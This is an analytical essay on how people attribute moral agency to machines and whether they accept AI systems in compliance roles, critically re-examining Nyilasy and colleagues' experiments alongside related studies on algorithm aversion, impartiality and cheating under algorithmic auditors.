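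The two dimensions also depend on the choice of characters. Kismet was the only machine, and the analysis used each character's average ratings, so it had only 13 cases. A set with more machines and no God might have produced different dimensions. Some groups of respondents disagreed about particular characters. For example, Republicans rated Kismet lower on agency than Democrats did. But Gray and colleagues made 234 such comparisons and found 23 significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 12 at the usual threshold.

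### An intentional agent and a suffering victim

In the 2012 paper, Gray and colleagues use these two dimensions to build a theory of moral judgement. They propose that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template in which one mind intends harm and another suffers it. They call this pair the moral dyad. The theory requires only that observers perceive the two minds, whether in people, groups, animals, robots or gods.

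When about 100 people each named the first morally wrong act they thought of, 51% named a direct harm such as murder or rape, 19% named stealing, and 10% named cheating or lying. People gave less weight to an agent's intentions and more to the consequences after researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporo-parietal junction. Gianotti and colleagues linked this brain region to voluntary fairness.

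The theory also predicts that people who perceive one half of the pair will infer the other. In one experiment, electric shocks of the same voltage hurt more when participants thought someone had given them on purpose. Gray and colleagues explain the trial of the pig in a similar way. A child had died, no human was to blame, and people looked for another culprit. They also cite a finding that American states with poorer health have more people who believe strongly in God, perhaps because people hold God responsible for suffering that no human caused. This finding is weaker evidence, since poverty could affect both health and religion.

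Forced labour fits the template well, because a mill owner intends to coerce people and they suffer as a result. An inspector who checks whether the owner is doing wrong neither coerces anyone nor is coerced, so the template has no obvious place for her unless she does wrong too, for example by taking a bribe to clear the mill.

### Wrongs without victims

*Psychological Inquiry* published the 2012 paper and invited other psychologists to comment on it. In *Is Anything Sacred Anymore?*, Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) agree that one person deliberately hurting another is the clearest example of an immoral act, but deny that people must perceive harm to think an act is wrong. Some people condemn cleaning a toilet with the national flag, though it hurts nobody. Many also think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that will otherwise kill five workmen, even though not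 pushing him leads to more deaths.

Ditto and colleagues suggest that people often feel an act is wrong first and then look for a culprit and a victim to make sense of the feeling. If so, judging something morally can lead people to attribute a mind to it. If a screening program clears a mill that turns out to use forced labour, angry customers might start to think that the program chose to ignore the forced labour, although they would have seen no intentions in it a week earlier. People would have no reason to look for intentions in a program that made no mistakes.

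Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Uhlmann (2012) argue in *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy* that people sometimes blame others for acts that involve no obvious agency. They think a theory centred on the person explains this better than one centred on intention and harm. On their view, perceived agency may increase blame without being necessary for it.

In *The Moral Dyad*, Gray, Waytz and Young (2012) replied that varied moral judgements can still share a deeper unity, and defended the dyad as a working template of interpersonal harm. The original paper had explained that a template works like people's picture of a dog as a furry, barking animal with a tail, which they hold even though they know that some dogs are hairless or don't bark. It had also compared cases without victims to a woman on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, who may be terrified although she knows she is safe. People may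 likewise go on sensing harm in an act after being told that it hurts nobody. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, later restated the view that perceived harm is the basis of moral judgement and not just an excuse that people find afterwards.

The comparison with dogs makes the theory more plausible but less bold. If the dyad is only a typical example, some wrongs can lack a victim, just as some dogs lack fur. Yet the 2012 paper claims that "all moral transgressions are fundamentally understood as agency plus experienced suffering". *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* similarly objects that supporters of the theory appeal to typical examples while describing the agent and the victim as strict requirements. The objection seems fair. The Grand Canyon answer also makes the strict version hard to test, because one can always suppose that people sense a harm they don't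 report.

Critics of the theory mostly accept its claim that people blame an agent more when they think it acted intentionally. For compliance, this claim matters more than the dispute about victims.

### From wrongdoers to compliers

Nyilasy and colleagues cite the 2012 paper both for the common view that morality requires a human mind and for the claim that people may see an agent without a humanlike mind as an appropriate moral agent for compliance tasks. These claims can both be true because they concern different tasks. But the theory of the dyad doesn't distinguish deciding what is right from upholding a rule, so it can't show that only deciding what is right requires a human mind.

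The moral template that Gray and colleagues describe gives little support to the claim that moral compliance requires a human mind. They think a moral agent has to seem capable of intending and acting, which is a much weaker requirement than seeming human. They give Google as an example of something people see as high in agency and low in experience, and they say that corporations can have responsibility but few rights. In their template, the victim is the one who suffers, and the agent doesn't have to be compassionate. Compassion is one of the abilities that Nyilasy and colleagues list when they describe the common view.

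The claim about humanlike minds is stronger. If people can treat a corporation as a moral agent without thinking that it feels anything, an unfeeling program might qualify too. Gray and colleagues even report that people tend to see heroes and villains as less sensitive to pain than others. But they say they focus mainly on immoral acts, and their agent is someone who does harm. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, similarly describes comparing acts that break a norm with a template of harm. The finding that perceived intention matters to judgements about wrongdoers therefore doesn't show that it matters to judgements about agents that keep a norm or check that others keep it.

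The theory counts against one version of the claim about observers. If people thought a complying program had no intentions at all, they would see it less as a moral agent than as something like a thunderstorm, which can cause harm but can't do wrong. The garment company might not mind, since customers can accept a tool without regarding it as any kind of agent. But accepting something in a compliance role would then be a separate reaction from seeing it as a moral agent, and the phrase "appropriate moral agent" conflates the two.

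Nyilasy and colleagues say that their own explanation goes beyond mental capacities to motives. But seeing AI as lacking experience and seeing it as lacking ulterior motives may be the same perception. In the 2007 survey, desire followed experience somewhat more closely than agency, so people who think that a program can't feel may for that reason think that it can't want a bonus. They may also think that it can't care about the workers. If this is right, a company that gives its program a warm voice and a friendly face could make it seem kinder and more corruptible at the same time. (This is a guess. "Desire" in the survey meant longing or hoping for things, which is broader than greed.)

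### Which human traits compliance seems to need

Nyilasy and colleagues also write that compliance does not require a "uniquely human" character, and cite the psychologist Nick Haslam. In *Dehumanization* (2006), a review of research on how people deny one another's humanity, Haslam distinguished two kinds of human trait. Uniquely human traits separate people from other animals, and include civility, moral sensibility, rationality and maturity. Human nature traits are typical of people whether or not animals share them, and include warmth, emotional responsiveness and depth. People who deny others uniquely human traits liken them to animals and see them as coarse, childish or driven by instinct. Those who deny others human nature traits liken them to machines and see them as cold and rigid.

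In Haslam's terms, Nyilasy and colleagues seem to have chosen the wrong kind of trait. Keeping a rule takes restraint and some ability to reason about what the rule requires, and these are close to what Haslam calls uniquely human. An inspector might manage without warmth, since a cold but scrupulous one can do good work, but warmth would not make up for a lack of self-control.

Correcting the term helps the argument more than it harms it. In Haslam's scheme, people typically see machines as lacking human nature traits, but checking suppliers does not mainly require those traits. A defender could therefore say that compliance draws on the human traits that people find easiest to imagine in a machine.

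Moral sensibility is a difficulty for this defence because it is one of the uniquely human traits, and people who grant that a machine is logical may still deny that it has any moral sense. Rigidity might reassure a supplier who fears favouritism, but it would worry a family whose child is about to lose her job at a mill. Haslam was also describing how people demean other people. Someone who calls a clerk a machine means that the clerk has lost something, but that doesn't show that people think a machine lacks anything it needs for its work.

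### Minds attributed to machines

Early research on machines and morality concentrated on decisions. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of decisions in areas including driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked machines making these decisions, even when the results were good, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel. They seemed to find a machine more acceptable when it only advised a human. This suggests that a machine's role affects how people react to it, although advising is not the same as complying. These studies predate modern chatbots, but they help explain why Nyilasy and colleagues could start from the view that people want a human mind behind moral decisions.

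People also seem to react less strongly when a machine does wrong. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, found weaker moral responses to unethical decisions by AI than by humans, and attributed the difference to people perceiving less agency and experience in AI. If the garment company's program wrongly dropped an honest mill, the public might similarly be less outraged than if a manager had done it, even though the workers would lose their jobs either way.

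Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, compared a much wider range of machines. They analysed answers from 975 people in the United States, each of whom saw 13 entities picked at random from a set of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each entity and rated it from 0 to 100. The questions about agency covered planning and self-control, and those about experience covered pain and pleasure. For moral agency, participants rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome.

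| Average rating | Lowest AI system | Highest AI system | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 94 |
| Experience | 5 (Roomba, a vacuum cleaner) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral agency | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (Tesla's Full Self-Driving car) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | 18 (Roomba) | 36 (Jennie) | 95 |

Participants saw little capacity for feeling in any of the AI systems, and rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they gave most of the systems noticeably higher scores for moral agency than for either kind of mind. On moral agency, ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat, and the Tesla about the same as a chimpanzee, though well below a corporation. A dinner plate got 9 out of 100 for moral agency, so these scores shouldn't be taken too literally.

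Moral agency ratings also depended on more than perceived mind. Cicero scored highest on agency but fairly low on moral agency, and the Tesla scored much higher on moral agency than one would expect from its perceived mind. Perhaps participants were thinking about how much damage a car can do. A compliance program might seem harmless by comparison because it only reads documents, even though its verdicts can lead to people losing their jobs.

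Among the AI systems, experience predicted moral agency about as strongly as agency did. This fits poorly with the theory of the dyad, which ties moral agency mainly to the capacity to plan and act. Ladak and colleagues also found that experience was more strongly related to moral agency for AI systems than for other entities, and agency less strongly. So observers may care more about whether a machine can feel than the examples of God and Google suggest, which would weaken the idea that they will readily see an unfeeling complier as a moral agent. But the study doesn't show that making a machine seem more able to feel would cause people to hold it responsible.

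Neither question about moral agency was about following or enforcing a rule. Someone could give a screening program a low score because it doesn't know what it is doing, and still trust it more than a manager to check a mill's payroll. Someone else could hold the program highly responsible for its mistakes and strongly oppose using it for that job.

People's views of AI minds also change easily. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which participants rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its answers to three short prompts. A supplier who argues with a compliance program every week may therefore come to see it very differently from a customer who has only read about it. Ladak and colleagues also cite a survey by Anthis and colleagues in which 10% of Americans believed ChatGPT was sentient and 20% believed at least some existing AI system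 was.

People's opinions of an AI system also don't always predict how much it influences them. Landes, Francis and Everett report in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but that the two were equally persuasive in everyday moral dilemmas. An inspector who insists that the screening program understands nothing may still change her mind about a mill after reading the program's verdict.

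## Whether people accept compliance by an agent without a human mind

People can doubt that a machine has much of a mind and still want it to check a company's suppliers. Nyilasy and colleagues ran five experiments on how people react when a company gives this job to an AI system instead of a human. In the first four, each participant read about either the AI or the human, not both.

### Four experiments with consumers

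In the first experiment, 300 U.S. residents read a short article about corporate ethics and then a description of a company that makes athletic shoes. Half read that a self-learning AI system, Evalu8, checked whether the company's manufacturing was ethical, and the other half read that one of the company's executives did. Both versions described the same training and tasks, and both mentioned the financial incentives to overlook problems. Participants then rated how likely they were to buy the shoes, from 1 to 7.

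Nyilasy and colleagues dropped people who had spent less than ten seconds on the article, which left 259. The average rating was 4.88 for the AI and 4.53 for the executive. This difference is small. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the AI would give the higher rating about 57% of the time.

The second experiment used 396 students at an Australian university and two products, T-shirts and milk, because shoppers associate labour abuses with clothing much more than with milk. The temptation was also different. The company stopped production whenever the agent flagged a problem, so ignoring one would avoid a costly interruption. The AI did better for both products, and the size of its advantage did not clearly depend on the product. Roughly a quarter of the students seem to have misremembered which kind of agent they had read about, judging by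 the statistic that Nyilasy and colleagues report for this check, compared with very few people in the first experiment. Such confusion usually makes a difference between groups look smaller, so it probably did not create the AI's advantage.

The third experiment, with 299 people, was about a bank. Participants said whether they would bank there and how appropriate the agent's actions were. Judging the actions appropriate is closer to acceptance than intending to buy is. The AI's advantage was much larger in this experiment, which may be because people are more suspicious of bankers than of shoe executives. The advantage held for each kind of question separately.

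The fourth experiment, with 601 people, again involved athletic shoes. Some participants also learned that the agent had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. In the table, *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Experiment | Average with AI | Average with a human | *d* |
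|---|---|---|---|
| 1: athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 | 0.26 |
| 2: milk | 5.14 | 4.64 | 0.42 |
| 2: T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 | 0.32 |
| 3: bank | 5.24 | 4.21 | 0.73 |
| 4: shoes, nothing known about the agent's past | 4.85 | 4.53 | 0.21 |
| 4: shoes, agent had put money first | 3.49 | 3.19 | 0.22 |

### Suspicion of hidden motives

Nyilasy and colleagues think the AI does better because people suspect it less of ulterior motives. In the bank experiment, participants rated ulterior motives at 3.02 out of 7 for the AI agent and 4.36 for the human one. People who suspected the agent less also tended to rate the bank better, and lower suspicion statistically accounted for some of the AI's advantage. But the analysis can't establish whether lower suspicion led to better ratings of the bank or the reverse. Participants rated the bank before they rated the agent's motives, so liking the arrangement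 may have led them to think well of the agent.

Nyilasy and colleagues designed the fourth experiment to test this explanation more directly. If suspicion explains the AI's advantage, giving people strong grounds to suspect both agents should remove it. But the AI led by 0.32 points when participants knew nothing about the agent's past and by 0.30 points when they knew it had put money first. The two gaps did not differ significantly (interaction p = .957).

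They reply that the story about the agent's past did not work as intended. It raised suspicion of both agents, but people still suspected the human more, at 5.34 compared with 4.84 for the AI. They take this as evidence of a deep-seated belief that humans are prone to self-interest. That reading is reasonable, but it means the experiment never really tested the explanation. The experiment was probably also too small to do so. By a rough calculation, with about 150 people in each group and ratings this variable, it would detect the complete disappearance of a 0.32-point gap less than a third of the time. The failed prediction therefore counts only weakly against the explanation, whose main support is still a correlation.

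The same figures show that people are willing to suspect an AI. Participants who heard about its bad record rated its ulterior motives at 4.84, while others rated those of a human they knew nothing about at 3.64. So people seem to assume by default that an AI has no hidden motives, but not to hold that belief firmly. Some of these participants may have been thinking of the people who owned or trained the system. Nyilasy and colleagues raise the possibility that consumers think employees can use an AI for their own ends, but leave it for later research.

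The agent's record also mattered much more than whether the agent was human. A bad record lowered purchase intentions by about 1.35 points, roughly four times the AI's advantage. The garment company's customers might care more about whether its inspections had failed before than about who or what carried them out.

### An executive with a bonus

In these four experiments, the human checker was an executive. All the stories mentioned financial incentives, and in three of them executives' pay depended on the company's profits or financial performance. Both groups read this, but the incentive applied only to the human, so the experiments compared an AI with a person who stood to gain from doing the job badly. A company that took forced labour seriously would probably choose someone without that incentive, such as an outside auditor on a fixed fee, but none of the experiments included such a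 person.

Nyilasy and colleagues deliberately included the temptation in the stories. They wanted to know whether people think AI is better at following rules when self-interest favors breaking them, not just in general, because companies write compliance codes to guard against self-interest. They also wanted situations in which participants would naturally think about the agent's intentions. Apart from the bad record in the fourth experiment, the stories did not describe how either agent behaved, so participants had to judge that for themselves.

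These are good reasons for the design, but they limit what we can conclude from it. Much compliance work involves no obvious temptation. A nurse who checks that colleagues have filled in a surgical checklist gains little by ignoring a gap, and people might see no advantage in replacing her.

Just thinking about human failings can make AI look better. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey that asked people how likely AI systems and human recruiters were to discriminate against them in hiring. Half answered about human recruiters first, which made human bias more prominent in their minds. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, said that AI "can look better, not just worse" once people make that comparison. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants had all just read about a reason for humans to cheat, which may have had a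 similar effect.

### Upholding the rules or writing them

The fifth experiment directly compared moral compliance with moral decision-making, using the garment company. Nyilasy and colleagues registered their plan in advance, dropped the article about corporate ethics, attributed the temptation to the company instead of an executive, and named the human Everett. Of the 302 participants, 153 read that the company had already committed to outside labour standards and needed someone to apply them consistently. The other 149 read that it had no such standards yet and needed someone to work out what they should be. Everyone then used a slider to show whether Everett or the AI, Evalu8, would lead to more ethical outcomes, from 0 (entirely Everett) to 100 (entirely Evalu8).

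The average was 46.89 for compliance and 34.47 for decision-making. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = .003), and it remained when Nyilasy and colleagues controlled for participants' general attitudes to AI. This is the paper's best evidence that people distinguish between the two roles.

But 46.89 is slightly below 50, the point at which the AI and the human come out equal. The reported figures allow a check on whether people really leaned towards the human. The standard deviation of the answers, a measure of their spread, was 38.38. Dividing it by the square root of the number of people gives the standard error, which is how far an average of this kind typically strays by chance:

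38.38 ÷ √153 ≈ 3.1

The average is 3.1 points below 50, which is one standard error, so chance could easily account for the difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 41 to 53. For decision-making, the standard error is about 2.9 and the average is 15.5 points below 50, more than five standard errors. So people clearly favoured the human for deciding on the rules, while they were less opposed to AI for upholding them and on average favoured neither.

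Nyilasy and colleagues' statement that people accept AI more readily in compliance than in decision-making therefore stands. Their stronger claim, that people evaluate AI more positively than humans in compliance roles, depends on the four experiments in which the human was an executive. The preference may have disappeared in the fifth experiment because there was no executive bonus, but that experiment also showed people both agents at once and asked about ethics instead of shopping.

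Although the average was near the middle, many participants must have put the slider close to one end or the other. The standard deviation was 38, and it would have been about 29 if the answers had been spread evenly from 0 to 100. The public may contain a large group that would welcome an AI inspector and another, about as large, that would object to one.

Participants also explained their answers in their own words. In the compliance group, 35% mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the decision-making group. In the compliance group, 33% said that moral matters need a human because they involve emotion, subjectivity and complexity, even though they had read that the rules were already settled. In the decision-making group, 52% gave this reason.

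The difference between the groups could also come from how open-ended the task was in each story. In the compliance story, the standards clearly spelled out how the company's suppliers could treat workers, and the job was to apply them in a routine way. The task in the decision-making story was much more open. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, reports that Nagtegaal found a similar split between simple and complex decisions. People thought algorithms were fairer for simple decisions because they saw humans as biased, but thought humans were fairer for complex ones because they believed algorithms ignore particular circumstances.

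So participants may have been reacting to how routine the job sounded, regardless of who had made the moral decision. A further experiment could describe a compliance officer who must decide whether an unusual wage deduction amounts to coercion. If people rejected the AI for that job, then they accept it only for simple work, and much real compliance work isn't simple. Nagtegaal also found that people considered a combination of human and algorithm fairest for complex decisions. The slider between Evalu8 and Everett gave participants no clear way to choose such a combination.

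### What the participants thought of the AI's mind

Nyilasy and colleagues want to show that people can accept a complying agent without attributing a humanlike mind to it. The main text of their paper reports ratings of ulterior motives, but none of agency or experience. To test the claim directly, researchers could ask participants how much Evalu8 could plan and feel, then check whether those who thought it could do little of either still approved of it.

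Participants probably thought Evalu8 felt very little, since Ladak and colleagues' participants rated every AI system low on experience. Evalu8's perceived agency is harder to guess. Nyilasy and colleagues called the AI "self-learning" so that it would seem to have some of the autonomy people take for granted in a human. If this worked, participants were accepting an agent they saw as able to act for itself. That would fit the claim that compliance doesn't require a humanlike mind, but not the claim that it requires no mind at all.

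Intending to buy something is also an indirect sign of acceptance, and nobody in the experiments spent any money. Somebody might buy the shoes because the company seems to be making an effort, and still think a person should do the checking.

The stories also removed one of the most common worries about machines, that they are less capable than people, by saying that both agents had the same training and describing their work identically. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, participants saw AI evaluators as less fair, less transparent and worse at identifying effective messages than human ones, and they made less effort when an AI did the evaluating. Doubts about the AI's ability explained much more of this reduced effort than doubts about its fairness or transparency did. A real company can only claim that its program is competent, and customers may not believe it.

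Other research on consumers suggests that using algorithms can hurt a company's image. *Not Relying on Emotions* (2025) found that people see organisations that use algorithms as less warm than those that use human experts, and support them less as a result. In *When the Automated fire Backfires*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that consumers may think less of a company's ethics if it lets algorithms make decisions about its staff. These findings are consistent with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, because warmth matters more when a company is dismissing someone than when it is checking whether a mill owner has told the truth.

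Nyilasy and colleagues gave the AI a name but left the human without one until the fifth experiment. They considered this a cautious choice, because a name makes an AI seem more human and so, presumably, more capable of bad motives. But the research on warmth in *Not Relying on Emotions* found that humanlike algorithms do less damage to an organisation's image, so the name may have helped the AI.

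### When people are the ones being judged

People seem to think differently about impartiality when it will be applied to them. A mill owner, who has something to fear from Evalu8, may therefore judge it differently from a customer who reads about it and has nothing to fear.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (2022), Claudy, Aquino and Graso asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human resources manager chose whom to hire and one where an AI did. Participants rated the AI as more impartial, with an average of 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial). Yet 76.7% wanted the human to decide whether to hire them. They also thought they had a better chance of getting the job that way. One participant explained, "The machine doesn't take into account my charm."

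Preferences changed when participants learned that the human was biased. In a second experiment, 369 people chose whether an impartial AI or a human who favoured certain kinds of people should make decisions about jobs, layoffs, loans and university places. When the human's bias worked in their favour, 63% chose the human, but only 19% did when it worked against them. When they didn't know whether the bias would help or hurt them, 37% chose the human. Many people evidently value impartiality mainly because it protects them from a bias that might hurt them.

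Claudy and colleagues say in their abstract that the preference for humans reverses when human bias becomes salient. That happened in their second experiment but not in their third, where 318 people imagined applying for a managerial job. Some imagined that others in their profession respected them, and the rest imagined that others looked down on them. In the first group 19.3% chose an AI interviewer, compared with 41.4% in the second, so most people in both groups still chose a human. This scenario may be closer to ordinary life, because participants weren't told that the interviewer was biased.

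If mill owners think in the same way, an honest owner who has lost contracts to better-connected rivals may welcome the screening program, while one who is friends with the inspector will not. That would be a point in the program's favour. But an owner with a good explanation for a strange payroll may also want a human who will listen to it.

Nyilasy and colleagues also compare their results with a 2024 paper by Castelo on perceived corruption. They say it found that people in more corrupt settings tend to prefer algorithms for allocating resources, because they expect algorithms to reduce corruption and raise productivity. Nyilasy and colleagues infer that people should favour AI compliance more where they are thinking about corruption, where they distrust officials, or where conflicts of interest are routine. This seems plausible, and it would help to explain why stories about executives'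 bonuses produced a preference for AI. However, the inference has not been tested across countries, and one of the reasons Castelo reports, higher productivity, has nothing to do with ulterior motives.

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) found that over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about redistribution, and that concern about biased decisions did not drive this preference.

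More often, people prefer humans. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, asked representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of them involving serious risks, and a strong majority in every country preferred a human decision-maker. The preference may be mild when people know how well each performs. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* asked people to choose between pairs of profiles, one human and one algorithmic, with equally good records on average. People were only 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose the human in a scenario about crime, and 4.3 points in one about loans. Those studies concerned decisions, so they don't show what people would say about upholding a settled rule. They suggest that a company should expect some resistance at first, and that evidence of good performance could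 overcome a lot of it.

### Whether people cheat more when a machine is checking

How people behave under inspection also shows whether they accept it. A mill owner may have no objection to the screening program because he expects to fool it.

Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, studied this in a laboratory. Each participant privately saw the result of a random draw and reported it, and higher reported numbers earned more money. A human or a machine might then check the report, and anyone caught lying paid a substantial fine. Only some participants knew how the checking worked.

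There were reasons to expect either result. People tend to think that machines make fewer mistakes and show no pity, which should discourage cheating. But being caught by a machine is less embarrassing, since a machine seems unlikely to think badly of the cheater. Earlier experiments by Cohn and colleagues, in which nobody could detect a lie, found that people cheated machines more than humans. Protte and Mir Djawadi also cite research showing that when Uber's prices surged, its drivers took profitable detours more often than conventional taxi drivers did, even though Uber tracked its drivers more closely.

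When participants understood the checking process, the amount they cheated did not differ significantly whether a human or a machine did the checking. When the process was a black box, they cheated more under the machine. Fewer of them exaggerated a little, and they tended either to report honestly or to claim as much as they could. They also cheated more under the black-box machine than under the one they understood.

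These results support part of the case for AI compliance, because a machine that people understand seems to deter cheating about as well as a person does. But the experiment had no victims, and Protte and Mir Djawadi deliberately left out motives such as civic duty, so people might behave differently if they were hiding forced labour.

Explaining the checks is also riskier in a supply chain than in a game with random numbers, because suppliers who know which signs the program looks for can hide them. The garment company would have to explain enough to convince its suppliers that the program is hard to fool, without revealing how to evade it.
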